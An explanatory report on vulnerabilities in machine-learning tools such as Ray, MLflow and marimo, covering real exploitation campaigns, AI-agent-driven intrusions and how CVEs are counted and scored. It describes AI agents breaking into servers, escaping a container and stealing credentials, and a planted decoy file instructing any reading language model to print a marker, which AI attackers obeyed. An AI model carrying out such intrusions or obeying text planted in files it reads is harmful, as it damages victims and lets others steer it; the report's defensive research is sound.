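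CVE-2026-80047 is less clear-cut. According to *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (2026) from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, one function in Transformers saved a model's Python file to the user's disk before asking for permission to run it. If the user said no, the code didn't run, but the file stayed in a folder from which Transformers might load it later. An attacker would therefore need a second step to do any harm, but the function still broke the library's own rule of asking before fetching remote code. CERT/CC knew of no fix when it published the note on 1 September.

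### What one malicious model can reach

If a company accepts that some models will run code, its safety depends on where it loads them. In JFrog's tests, a malicious model on Seldon Core could copy or change other models because they shared a container, while KServe kept models isolated from each other.

Changing the other models can also harm people who never load a model. JFrog gives the example of a programmer who asks a company's chatbot to recommend a Python package for computer vision. If an attacker has tampered with the server, the chatbot could recommend a package that gives the attacker control of the programmer's computer.

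JFrog published these results in August 2024, so they may not describe either platform today. An operator can get a more reliable answer by checking whether models in a current installation share a container, and which files and credentials that container can access.

### From a public model to the company registry

JFrog also described how an attacker could use one model to spread through a company:

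1. The attacker uploads a malicious model to a public site such as Hugging Face and makes it look useful.
2. A data scientist at the company downloads and loads it, which runs the attacker's code on the data scientist's machine.
3. From there, the attacker gains control of the company's model registry. The registry may have no login, the data scientist's machine may hold a password for it, or the attacker may exploit a flaw in its software.
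4. The attacker adds malicious code to the models already in the registry.
5. Other employees and production servers load the latest versions as part of their normal work, and the code runs on their machines too.

This demonstrated how attackers could combine several weaknesses, but it was not an attack on a real company. Other work supports some of the steps. IBM's testers found an MLflow password in a data scientist's notebook, and in SageMaker they replaced a stored model with one that ran their code. JFrog's prediction that the code would keep spreading like a worm is more speculative, because it requires each new victim to load an infected model without the company noticing.

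The attacker also needs permission to change models in the registry, not just to download them. The altered models would have to keep working well, or users would start looking for the cause. If the company's machines accepted only a format such as safetensors, the attacker could still damage a model's weights but couldn't use the file to run code.

The main weakness in the company's defences would be its trust in its own registry. A careful engineer might refuse to load a stranger's model from the internet but would load a colleague's fraud-detection model without hesitation if it had worked the day before. Warnings about untrusted files wouldn't help, because the engineer would have no reason to distrust this one.

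## Have attackers used these flaws?

Attackers have used several of these flaws, mostly ones that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Few victims have come forward, so most of what the public knows comes from security companies. Some of these companies look for hacked machines on the internet, and others run decoys that look like real targets and record what attackers do.

### What each kind of evidence can show

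| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | Somebody made the attack work, usually on their own machine | Whether any attacker has tried it |
| Scanning | Somebody is looking for servers, perhaps ones that run the software | Whether they know about the flaw or mean to use it |
| Attack on a decoy | An attacker tried the flaw, and what they did next | Whether the same attack has worked on a real company's server |
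| KEV listing | CISA is satisfied that attackers have exploited the flaw | Who the victims were, how many there were and what they lost |
| Confirmed victim | The attack worked against a real organisation | How often it works elsewhere |

CISA also grades the evidence in individual CVE records. The grade "poc" means a proof of concept exists, and "active" means attackers are using the flaw.

Hugging Face is the clearest confirmed victim, because it published its own account of how a malicious dataset ran code on its systems in July 2026. MLflow's webhook flaw has no confirmed victim.

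### Ray's missing login

Ray is an open-source program that spreads Python work, such as training a model, across a group of machines called a cluster. Users send it jobs, and a job can be any command. Ray did not check who was sending a job, so anyone who could reach its dashboard over the network could run code on the cluster.

In late 2023, the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that develops it. Anyscale fixed four in version 2.8.1. It disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which covers Ray's lack of a login and has a severity score of 9.8.

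Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run users' code, and that its documentation tells operators to enforce security outside the cluster. According to Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors running applications, Anyscale accepted that Ray should eventually have a login but said that adding one was complex and could break existing installations.

The first argument is weaker because not all of Ray's instructions matched it. Oligo found that the official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on every network interface. On a cloud machine without a firewall, this can open the dashboard to the whole internet. Users who followed the guide could therefore break the rule given elsewhere in Ray's documentation.

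In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been using Ray's missing login for about seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters. Ray's dashboard displays a history of past jobs, so Oligo could read many of the attackers' commands. The attackers had copied password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords that an attacker can try to crack) from some machines. On others, they had opened connections back to their own computers so they could keep typing commands.

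Most of the compromised clusters had programs for mining cryptocurrency, which let attackers earn money from other people's computing power. Machines for training models are particularly attractive targets because they often contain expensive graphics chips. One attacker's account ranked 148th out of 3,216 in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

Oligo also found passwords for company databases and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment service Stripe. Attackers could have taken these, but Oligo's report gives no example of an attacker using one. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power attackers might have controlled were worth almost a billion dollars. The victims' losses could have been much smaller.

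Even so, this is some of the best evidence of attacks on machine-learning tools, because Oligo saw commands succeed on real clusters. It didn't name the victims but said they included medical companies and universities. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, gives the same dates and sectors but cites Oligo for them, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The oldest malicious job Oligo found dates from 5 September 2023, before the public disclosure. Attackers may well have discovered on their own that Ray required no login, since its documentation described how to submit jobs.

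### The second ShadowRay campaign

Ray's missing login was still attracting attackers two years later. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a campaign that Oligo discovered in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. They believe that a different group was responsible. The attack worked roughly as follows:

1. The attackers sent a job to many Ray dashboards telling each server to contact an address they were watching. Any server that did so had just revealed that it would run their commands.
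2. They sent another job that counted the cluster's processors and graphics chips, then claimed about 60% of them for mining. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the limit was meant to avoid attention.
3. They used Ray's own scheduling to run their program on every machine in the cluster.
4. Each machine downloaded the latest version of the program every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site for sharing code.
5. Compromised clusters then sent test jobs to other Ray dashboards.

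GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and they moved to GitHub five days later. After GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they had a new account within two hours.

One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. A server elsewhere had access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that attackers stole database credentials, so some victims probably lost more than computing time.

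Lumelsky and Elbaz call the result a self-propagating botnet, a network of hijacked machines that grows by itself. But in their description, the compromised clusters only found new targets, and the attackers sent the full program after a target responded. The attackers' quick recovery suggests that software may have handled this step too, but the report doesn't prove that the process ran without people.

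The attackers' code also contained detailed explanatory comments and pointless messages. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude from these that a language model wrote the code, which is plausible. If so, the attackers used AI as a programming tool, a much smaller role than choosing victims or carrying out the attack.

### How many Ray servers are exposed?

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers open to the internet at more than 230,000 in one part of their write-up and over 200,000 in another. Their figures come from Shodan, a search engine that connects to addresses across the internet and records the responses. Their earlier research had found only a few thousand, but one of their captions describes the growth as tenfold, which would imply a much higher starting point.

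The total is best read as an upper limit on the number of Ray servers that attackers could take over from the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the servers are decoys, and they confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised. The publicity around ShadowRay probably led researchers to set up more decoys, which would account for some of the growth. However, the total leaves out clusters inside company networks, which Shodan can't detect.

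### A web page that runs jobs on a developer's computer

Many developers run Ray on their own computers, where outsiders normally can't reach it. The developer's browser can, however, and CVE-2025-62593 let a malicious web page take advantage of this through DNS rebinding:

1. The developer visits a malicious website or a page with a malicious advertisement, and the browser loads a script from the attacker's domain.
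2. The attacker changes the domain's DNS record so that it points to the developer's own computer.
3. The script sends a new request to the same domain. The browser allows this because the scheme, host and port haven't changed, provided that the attacker's site used the same port as Ray. But the request now goes to Ray.
4. Ray accepts the request as a job and runs the attacker's command.

Ray was designed to block browser requests to its sensitive functions. It rejected any request whose User-Agent, a line of text that identifies the browser, started with "Mozilla", as it does in all the major browsers. But the web standard for such requests lets a script change the User-Agent, as MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* explains, so a script could bypass the check. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) lists Firefox and Safari as browsers in which this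 worked. Ray 2.52.0 contains the fix.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.4, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it important rather than critical, because the victim has to visit a page and the DNS rebinding has to succeed. CISA seemed to agree at first: in November 2025 it graded the evidence as "poc" (proof of concept) and judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack.

CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to fix it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. By contrast, agencies had two weeks to fix the exploited flaws in marimo and MLflow.

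CISA's listing doesn't reveal whether the attacks came through victims' browsers. The best-documented attempt, by the RondoDox botnet, did not come through a browser, and it could not have worked. Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet* reports that the botnet's operators tried 174 different exploits in less than nine months, often sending several unrelated ones to the same machine. The security-ratings company Bitsight had followed the botnet since May 2025, and its decoys recorded the first attempt on the Ray flaw on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE record appeared. A proof of concept was already public by then.

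The operators had copied the attack badly. Their requests had a User-Agent that began with "Mozilla", the one thing Ray's check blocked. Because they were attacking servers directly rather than through a browser, they could have used almost any other User-Agent. The attempt shows that criminals were following news about Ray closely, but it isn't evidence that anyone had attacked a developer through a web page.

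### Marimo's open terminal

Marimo includes a terminal, which the browser reaches through a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can keep sending messages. Marimo checked the user's login before accepting other WebSocket connections, but for the terminal it checked only its running mode and whether the computer supported the feature, according to MITRE's *marimo Affected by Pre-Auth Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* (2026). Anyone who could connect got a command line with all the permissions of the marimo process. The flaw, CVE-2026-39987, has a severity score of 9.3, and version 0.23.0 fixes it.

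Marimo's advisory appeared at 21:50 UTC on 8 April 2026. Within hours, the cloud security company Sysdig had set up decoys running vulnerable versions of marimo with several cloud providers. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory:

| Time on 9 April (UTC) | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 07:31 | Ran a short script to confirm that commands worked, and left after nine seconds |
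| 07:33 | Came back and looked through the folders |
| 07:43 | Read a settings file containing fake Amazon keys, searched for SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), and left at 07:45 |
| 08:57 | Repeated the test and read the settings file again |

The attacker read the keys 13 minutes after first connecting, far too quickly for most companies to respond. Sysdig describes a complete theft of credentials in under three minutes, but that figure covers only the third visit.

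The 9 hours and 41 minutes is the time until somebody attacked one of Sysdig's decoys, and attackers could have reached a real server sooner. The CVE record appeared almost ten hours after the attack on the decoy, so a company that watched only for new CVEs would have had no warning.

During the first 12 hours, one internet address attacked the terminal and another 125 only probed the decoys, for example by checking which ports were open. Many of those probes may not have been aimed at marimo, since every machine on the internet receives them. The attacking address could have been a relay that hid the attacker's real location.

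Sysdig suggests the speed is a sign that attackers are using AI to read advisories and write exploits. But it also found that the attacker seemed to be exploring by hand, mistyping a command, trying folders one at a time and taking breaks between visits, like a person working through a list of targets. AI could still have written the opening test script. No exploit code was public, but the attacker hardly needed any, because the advisory gave the terminal's address and explained that it had no login check. A competent person could have carried out the attack without help, so the case offers little support for Sysdig's suggestion.

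More attackers soon used the exploit. The Hacker News reports that Sysdig recorded 662 uses from 11 addresses between 11 and 14 April. In some of them, the attacker installed a version of NKAbuse from a page on Hugging Face. NKAbuse is malware that lets its operator control a machine remotely. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 23 April. CISA's notes in the CVE record link to Sysdig's decoy study, so the listing and the study may not be independent evidence.

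### Attacks by AI agents and by a person

A month later, Sysdig had much better evidence of an attacker using AI. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on 10 May that began with marimo's terminal. The attacker copied two cloud credentials from the notebook's machine and used them to fetch an SSH key from Amazon's service for storing secrets. The attacker then used the key to log in to a bastion, a gateway machine through which administrators reach a private network, and from there copied an internal database in under two minutes.

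Clark argues that an AI agent controlled the later stages, making up its commands as it went. One sign was a note in Chinese among the commands, meaning "See what else we can do." The attacker also guessed which tables the database contained without having seen anything that identified the application. The commands arrived in quick succession from six addresses, and the attacker formatted them so that another program could easily read the results. A person or a ready-made script could account for some of these signs, but an AI agent is the simplest explanation for all of them.

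Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, although the times in the same report add up to nearly 69 minutes. The report doesn't specify whether the target was a decoy, but it probably was, because Sysdig had detailed records from the notebook, the cloud account and the gateway. In a separate case, Sysdig recorded an AI agent that used the same flaw to break out of marimo's container and copy the passwords and keys stored in a Kubernetes cluster.

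In September 2026, Sysdig reported an even faster attack and attributed it to a human. The attacker connected to marimo at 18:57:22 and logged in to the SSH gateway eight seconds later, according to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026).

The eight-second figure measures how quickly the attacker's finished scripts ran. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*, the attacker had already spent about four hours writing and testing tools, and had left eight scripts on the notebook's machine. The attacker entered more than 850 commands over the nine-hour session. A company watching that machine would have had several hours to notice the intruder before the gateway login.

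Sysdig had also left a trap for AI agents, a file instructing any language model that read it to print a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker that Sysdig had studied on this flaw printed the marker. The September attacker looked at the file twice and never did. This is good evidence that the attacker was human, though an agent designed to ignore such instructions would have behaved the same way. The trap indicates that the notebook was a decoy, so the attack had no known victim.

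Attacks by AI agents had become much more common by November. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), published by the cloud security company Wiz, reports "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over three weeks. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, but part of its evidence is unusually direct, because it obtained one attacker's leaked logs and could compare them with what happened to the targets. Wiz had also linked nine disclosed incidents at AI developer platforms to the same trend.

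The same month, CISA flagged a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that AI agents had used the flaw to get full control of a machine before the developers had a fix.

### Is an attack within hours typical?

Attackers have also exploited two flaws in Langflow, a program for building AI applications out of ready-made parts. According to Sysdig, they exploited CVE-2026-33017 within 20 hours, again before anyone had published an exploit. The other flaw, CVE-2026-0768, let outsiders run Python code without logging in. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on it on 1 September. Its low CVE number suggests that the identifier dates from early in the year, so attackers may have taken months to use a flaw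 that sounds just as useful to them.

Godinho's figures for the RondoDox botnet also show widely varying delays before flaws were used. The figures cover 11 flaws disclosed in 2025. The operators tried the Ray flaw before its CVE appeared and two others within five days. They took at least 30 days to start using the other eight, and more than eight months in one case. But these delays are for a single group, and other attackers may have been quicker. Most of the flaws were also in software unrelated to machine learning.

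Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock project, which found that the median time between disclosure and exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in recent years. In 2023, attackers used 44% of exploited flaws within 24 hours. Such figures can make the average flaw look more dangerous than it is, because they leave out the many flaws that no one is known to have exploited. Companies that run decoys also have more reason to publicise a fast attack than a slow one.

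Marimo's flaw was about as easy to exploit as a flaw can be. It is realistic to expect attacks within a day on an internet-facing server with a flaw like that, but much less so if exploiting the flaw requires an account or a victim's help.

### Has anyone attacked a notebook through XSS?

There appears to be no public report of a real attack in which XSS in a notebook page led to code running on the victim's machine. JFrog's attack through MLflow's failure card was a demonstration, and none of the attacks described above used that method.

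The closest case is the Ray flaw that attackers could exploit through a browser. There too, a script in the victim's browser sends code to a program on the victim's computer, but the script runs in the attacker's own page, so the attack isn't XSS. It is also unclear whether the attacks that led CISA to list the flaw involved a browser.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. Sysdig's marimo decoys waited for attackers to connect, so they wouldn't record an XSS attack unless someone was using them to open notebooks and click buttons. Shodan wouldn't find one either. An XSS attack would probably become known only if a company investigated a data scientist's computer after a break-in and published the results. Even then, the investigators could mistake the attacker's code for the user's own.

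Still, such attacks are probably rare, because they depend on a victim's help, while Ray and marimo let attackers run commands without it. A criminal who wants graphics chips for mining can target those instead, but an attacker who wants one particular company's models might need a victim's help, especially if the company keeps its notebook servers off the internet.

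## How does a flaw become a counted CVE, and what is left out?

Nobody has publicly reported an XSS attack on a real notebook user, but the CVE list includes many flaws that would make one possible. A flaw gets onto the list only if somebody reports it and a CNA, an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers, accepts it as a vulnerability. The CNA also decides how many numbers to give a group of related flaws. A program's CVE count therefore depends partly on who examined the program and where they sent their reports.

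### From the finder to the CVE list

A flaw usually reaches the list like this:

1. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately to the program's maintainers, a bounty platform or a CNA.
2. Whoever receives the report checks that the attack works.
3. A CNA reserves a CVE number.
4. The CNA publishes a record that describes the flaw, names the affected versions and links to a public source. It often includes a severity score.
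5. Other databases copy the record. Some add their own score, version range or identifier.

*The CVE program's new rules*, by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, quotes the main test for assigning a CVE number. A CNA should assign one if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will become public, and the product is within the CNA's scope. If one CNA declines, another can take the case. Two CNAs sometimes number the same flaw because neither has talked to the other, according to the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*.

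### GitHub, huntr and JFrog

Maintainers of open-source projects often get CVE numbers from GitHub, which is also a CNA. A maintainer drafts a private advisory, asks GitHub for a number and publishes the advisory once a fix is ready. GitHub's public advisory database also includes flaws that other CNAs have numbered, so a GitHub identifier doesn't mean that GitHub assigned the CVE.

The bounty site Huntr used to cover open-source software in general and was, according to Protect AI, the world's fifth-largest CNA. Protect AI bought it in 2023 and narrowed it to AI.

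Under huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, as of September 2025, a new report stays private while the project's maintainer decides whether it is valid. If the maintainer doesn't respond, huntr's staff decide within 45 days. A valid report earns the finder a bounty and, where appropriate, a CVE. Huntr publishes the report 90 days after submission unless the maintainer asks for more time, so a flaw can become public before it is fixed. If a maintainer doesn't want a CVE, huntr usually agrees, but it can overrule the maintainer if the flaw seriously endangers many users.

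The bounties influence which flaws people look for. Huntr has offered up to ten times its normal payment for flaws that let an attacker read or change models or training data. A program on its bounty list will probably attract more scrutiny, and so more CVEs, than an equally flawed one that isn't.

Bounties also attract bad reports. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects include Airflow, a popular tool for scheduling data pipelines, no longer accepts reports through huntr. According to the foundation's *huntr.com discontinued*, "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", perhaps because of language models or the closure of other bounty programmes. People can still report flaws directly to the foundation, but it doesn't pay them.

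JFrog took a shorter route with MLflow's recipe flaw because the company is a CNA and can publish a record without an outsider's agreement. GCVE's *Insufficient sanitization in MLflow leads to XSS when running an untrusted recipe* (2024) shows that JFrog reserved CVE-2024-27132 on 20 February 2024 and published the record three days later. JFrog also sells tools for detecting flaws, so it has an interest in a long list of serious ones, although that doesn't make the flaws any less real.

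AI companies could soon add many more CVE records. A six-month pilot, described in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, lets leading AI labs assign CVE IDs to flaws that their models find in other people's software. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the lab can publish a record after 72 hours unless another CNA has already done so. A person must check each finding, and the lab must not assign an ID to a flaw that matters only in an unsupported or unrealistic set-up. CNAs were already struggling before the pilot. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (July 2026), participants report sharply higher workloads and more effort separating real findings from noise.

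### What the National Vulnerability Database still checks

The US standards agency NIST, which runs the NVD, used to aim to analyse every CVE, adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. The number of CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

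Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups, which The Hacker News (2026) lists as:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a presidential order defines it

Other CVEs still appear in the NVD, but NIST doesn't schedule them for analysis. It treated most of its old backlog the same way. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular record, and it will if it has time.

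The exploited flaws in MLflow, Ray and marimo qualify for NIST's analysis because CISA listed them. It is harder to tell whether an unexploited flaw in a less common tool, such as Weave or Deep Lake, would qualify, because that depends on what federal agencies have installed. A record may therefore lack the analysis only because NIST considers the software a low priority.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. This saves work, but it removes a check on companies that score their own discoveries. Under the new policy, CVE-2024-27132 would probably have only JFrog's score.

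### One flaw with seven names and two scores

CVE-2024-27132 has at least six other identifiers:

| Identifier | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| JFSA-2024-000631930 | JFrog |
| GHSA-6749-m5cp-6cg7 | GitHub |
| PYSEC-2024-240 | The Python community's advisory database |
| BIT-mlflow-2024-27132 | Bitnami, which packages open-source software |
| PT-2024-4085 | Positive Technologies, a Russian security company |
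| BDU:2024-04534 | Russia's state vulnerability database |

Anyone who added up entries from all these databases without matching the names would count the flaw seven times.

JFrog gave the flaw a score of 7.5, which is high, and the NVD gave it 9.6, which is critical. Both assumed that the attacker works over a network without an account, needs the victim's help, and can do serious damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the victim's data. They differed on two choices in the CVSS formula:

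- **Attack complexity** is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. JFrog chose high and the NVD chose low.
- **Scope** changes if the attack affects something outside the authority that governs the flawed program. JFrog chose unchanged and the NVD chose changed.

Putting all four combinations into the formula gives these scores:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
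|---|---|---|
| **High complexity** | 7.5 (JFrog) | 8.3 |
| **Low complexity** | 8.8 | 9.6 (NVD) |

The complexity rating accounts for 1.3 points of the gap and the scope rating for 0.8. In JFrog's version, the formula adds an ease-of-attack score of 1.6 and an impact score of 5.9. Low complexity raises the ease-of-attack score to 2.8. A changed scope raises the impact score slightly, to 6.0, and multiplies the total by 1.08.

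The record doesn't explain either choice. The NVD's view of complexity is more convincing because the attacker writes the recipe to fail, and the formula already counts the need for a victim separately. JFrog may have rated the complexity high because the victim has to be using Jupyter.

JFrog has the better case on scope, because MLflow runs in the victim's kernel and the attacker's Python ends up in the same kernel with the same permissions. The NVD probably followed the usual practice for XSS, in which a flaw in a website harms a visitor's browser. Combining the NVD's rating for complexity with JFrog's rating for scope gives 8.8, a score that neither published.

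Most of the other published scores are copies of these two. Ecosyste.ms's copy of GitHub's advisory, from about April 2024, has JFrog's 7.5, while the later version in CIRCL's *Cross-site Scripting in MLFlow* (2024) has the NVD's 9.6. A count of critical flaws in MLflow could therefore have risen by one with no change to the software or to what anyone knew about it.

Neither number measures how likely an attack is. EPSS, a statistical forecast of whether attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, put the chance at under 1% in November 2026, according to GCVE.

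### Can a language model settle the score?

Some companies want language models to score reports because people can't keep up. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, October 2026) tested eight models, with up to four kinds of prompt each, on 240 huntr reports for which the finder and the maintainer had agreed on a score.

The best prompted models gave the right severity level for 49.58% of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Training small models on past reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports they tested on, so that figure is probably too high.

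The models tended to score reports too high. Every combination of model and prompt did so for at least 45.4% of the reports, and the worst did so for 91.0%, though one combination also scored 47.9% of the reports too low. When the prompt included an example, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low.

Feng and colleagues examined four reports to find out why. The models scored "could lead to" as damage that had already happened, and scored missing details as the worst case. They also got scope wrong. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. Its scope is unchanged because Word and the files come under the same authority, but every model in the main test answered "changed".

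XSS was among the five kinds of flaw hardest for the models to score. Its severity depends on where the script runs, as it did with MLflow, and reports often don't make this clear.

The study's models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were old by the time it appeared, so the 49.58% is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The researchers tried two newer ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. Opus, which could run Python and consult the specification, did the arithmetic correctly every time. But when a report described a way to change an account's email address without a password, Opus scored it 6.1 on the assumption that the attacker would then take over the account, which the finder hadn't claimed. It lowered the score to 4.2 when the researchers separated the finder's claims from the evidence.

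The agreed scores aren't a neutral standard either, because finders help negotiate them and usually earn more for severe flaws. For the report about email addresses, huntr published a score of 8.1 and the NVD published 3.5. Their scores differed on three of the four reports, though four is too few to show how common such differences are.

### Which versions of MLflow had the recipe flaw?

JFrog's record and GitHub's advisory agree that CVE-2024-27132 affects MLflow up to version 2.9.2, but other databases differ:

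- Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-4085* (2024) lists only versions before 2.4.1 and recommends upgrading to 2.4.1, which would leave the user exposed.
- Exploit Intel gives two ranges on one page, one of which wrongly leaves out 2.9.2.
- OSV has a correct range, but its list of individual versions jumps from 2.2.0 to 2.9.0. A scanner that used only the list would miss someone running 2.5.0.

The records probably also list versions too early to be affected. They include the earliest versions of MLflow, but HiddenLayer's *Pickle Load on Recipe Run Leading to Code Execution* (2024) dates another flaw in Recipes to version 1.27.0, which suggests that Recipes didn't exist before then.

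Positive Technologies' database also lists Jupyter Notebook as an affected product. A count of Jupyter's flaws from that database would include this one, although the error was in MLflow's code and upgrading Jupyter wouldn't fix it.

*VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026), a blog series about vulnerability databases, lists conflicting information, missing flaws and slow updates among their most common problems. In September, CISA set out a framework for improving CVE data, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026).

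### Nine numbers for one unsafe habit

In June 2024, HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, published nine CVEs for the way MLflow loads files with pickle. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024) brings them together:

| CVE | What MLflow loads | Affected from version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-37052 and CVE-2024-37053 | scikit-learn models | 1.1.0 |
| CVE-2024-37054 | Models in PyFunc, MLflow's general format | 0.9.0 |
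| CVE-2024-37055 | pmdarima models | 1.24.0 |
| CVE-2024-37056 | LightGBM models | 1.23.0 |
| CVE-2024-37057 | TensorFlow models | 2.0.0rc0 |
| CVE-2024-37058 | LangChain agents | 2.5.0 |
| CVE-2024-37059 | PyTorch models | 0.5.0 |
| CVE-2024-37060 | A pickle file in a recipe | 1.27.0 |

The attack is much the same each time. The malicious code runs when the victim uses MLflow to load the model or run the recipe.

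Counting by identifier gives nine flaws. Counting by the kind of file gives eight, because two of the identifiers cover scikit-learn models. HiddenLayer's *Cloudpickle and Pickle Load on Sklearn Model Load Leading to Code Execution* places both flaws in a single function, and each of the two pickle tools in the title presumably has its own identifier. Counting by root cause gives one, because in every case MLflow passes a file from someone else to pickle without making sure it is safe. It would also be reasonable to count two, treating recipes as a separate problem from models.

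HiddenLayer's count is consistent with the rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older guide, tells CNAs to ask whether each flaw is "independently fixable", and the newer rules keep the phrase. MLflow's developers could fix the LightGBM loader without changing the PyTorch loader, so the two flaws can have separate CVE numbers. The rule makes sense for people installing patches, who need to know exactly what a new version fixes. It is less useful for comparing programs, because the same mistake gets eight CVEs if a developer repeats it in eight places but only one if it is in a shared function.

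The total also depends on which CNA assigns the numbers. GCVE's *CVE-2024-37052* (2024) shows that HiddenLayer assigned the numbers for its own findings. JFrog might have assigned none, given its view of libraries that load pickle files. Huntr's 2025 guidelines normally treat pickle loading in a local library as informational, but make an exception for servers that outsiders can attack by uploading a pickle file. MLflow includes a server, but the malicious code usually runs on the machine that loads the model, so huntr could have decided either way.

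These records can also cause false scanner warnings. GitLab's *CVE-2024-37060* (2024) describes the recipe flaw as affecting version 1.27.0 "or newer". MLflow 3.0 removed Recipes, so a scanner that applied this range as written would warn people about a feature they no longer have. The Python database filed the same flaw as PYSEC-2026-1647, according to Corgea's *MLFlow unsafe deserialization*, so a chart of that database's identifiers by year would show a 2024 flaw as part of a rise in 2026.

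### Why 897 CVEs weren't 897 flaws in machine-learning tools

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, produced a much larger number by searching GitHub issues, where people publicly report bugs and ask questions. They searched popular machine-learning projects, each with more than 1,000 stars, for issues containing "cve", "vuln", "threat", "attack" or "secur".

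This produced 3,236 issues from 289 projects. The researchers kept only the issues that contained a properly formatted CVE number, which left 897 distinct CVEs in 350 issues from 94 projects. They then checked which numbers were still valid, which reduced the set to 834.

A CVE number in a project's issues doesn't mean that the project has the flaw. A user may have scanned a container that includes the project and pasted in the results, which also cover the other software in the container. Someone may ask whether a flaw affects the project and learn that it doesn't, or a developer may mention a CVE to explain an upgrade.

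The study's results suggest that this happened often. It attributes the most severe flaws to dependencies that include the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the encryption library OpenSSL. A flaw in Vim can be a problem for someone whose container includes the editor, but a machine-learning developer didn't write Vim and can't fix the flaw.

Foundjem and colleagues report that vulnerabilities were most prominent in TensorFlow, OpenCV, Notebook and NumPy. "Notebook" is probably the Jupyter Notebook repository, and its place on the list might only show that Jupyter has many users who run scanners and post the results, not that it is unusually insecure. The researchers recognise that their counts favour common tools and propose using percentages as well, but these would still be based on mentions rather than actual flaws.

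Searching issues also misses flaws in the projects themselves, because good practice is to report serious flaws privately. The study is better evidence of which CVEs machine-learning developers and users discuss. Jiang and colleagues counted security fixes in Jupyter's code, which at least measures work its developers did.

### Flaws that never get a number

Inherent flaws are probably the largest gap in CVE counts. A malicious model file that exploits one usually doesn't get a CVE either. The rules that Semgrep quotes forbid CNAs from treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, though CNAs can assign a CVE to a legitimate product that someone has modified to be malicious.

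A finding that earns a bounty may still not get a CVE. In *New top bounty*, Huntr offered up to $3,000 for attacks hidden in model files but couldn't confirm that they would get CVEs.

When a developer disputes a flaw, the outcome depends on the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Ray's missing login has a CVE number even though its developer, Anyscale, objected, while most of the missing logins that JFrog described in other platforms have none. A company comparing these products by CVE count would rate Ray worse for a weakness that the others shared.

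Silent fixes are harder to find. If JFrog hadn't reported MLflow's dataset flaw, outsiders reading the vague release note would have had little reason to request a CVE. Nobody knows how many similar fixes remain unreported, because anyone who recognised one could report it.

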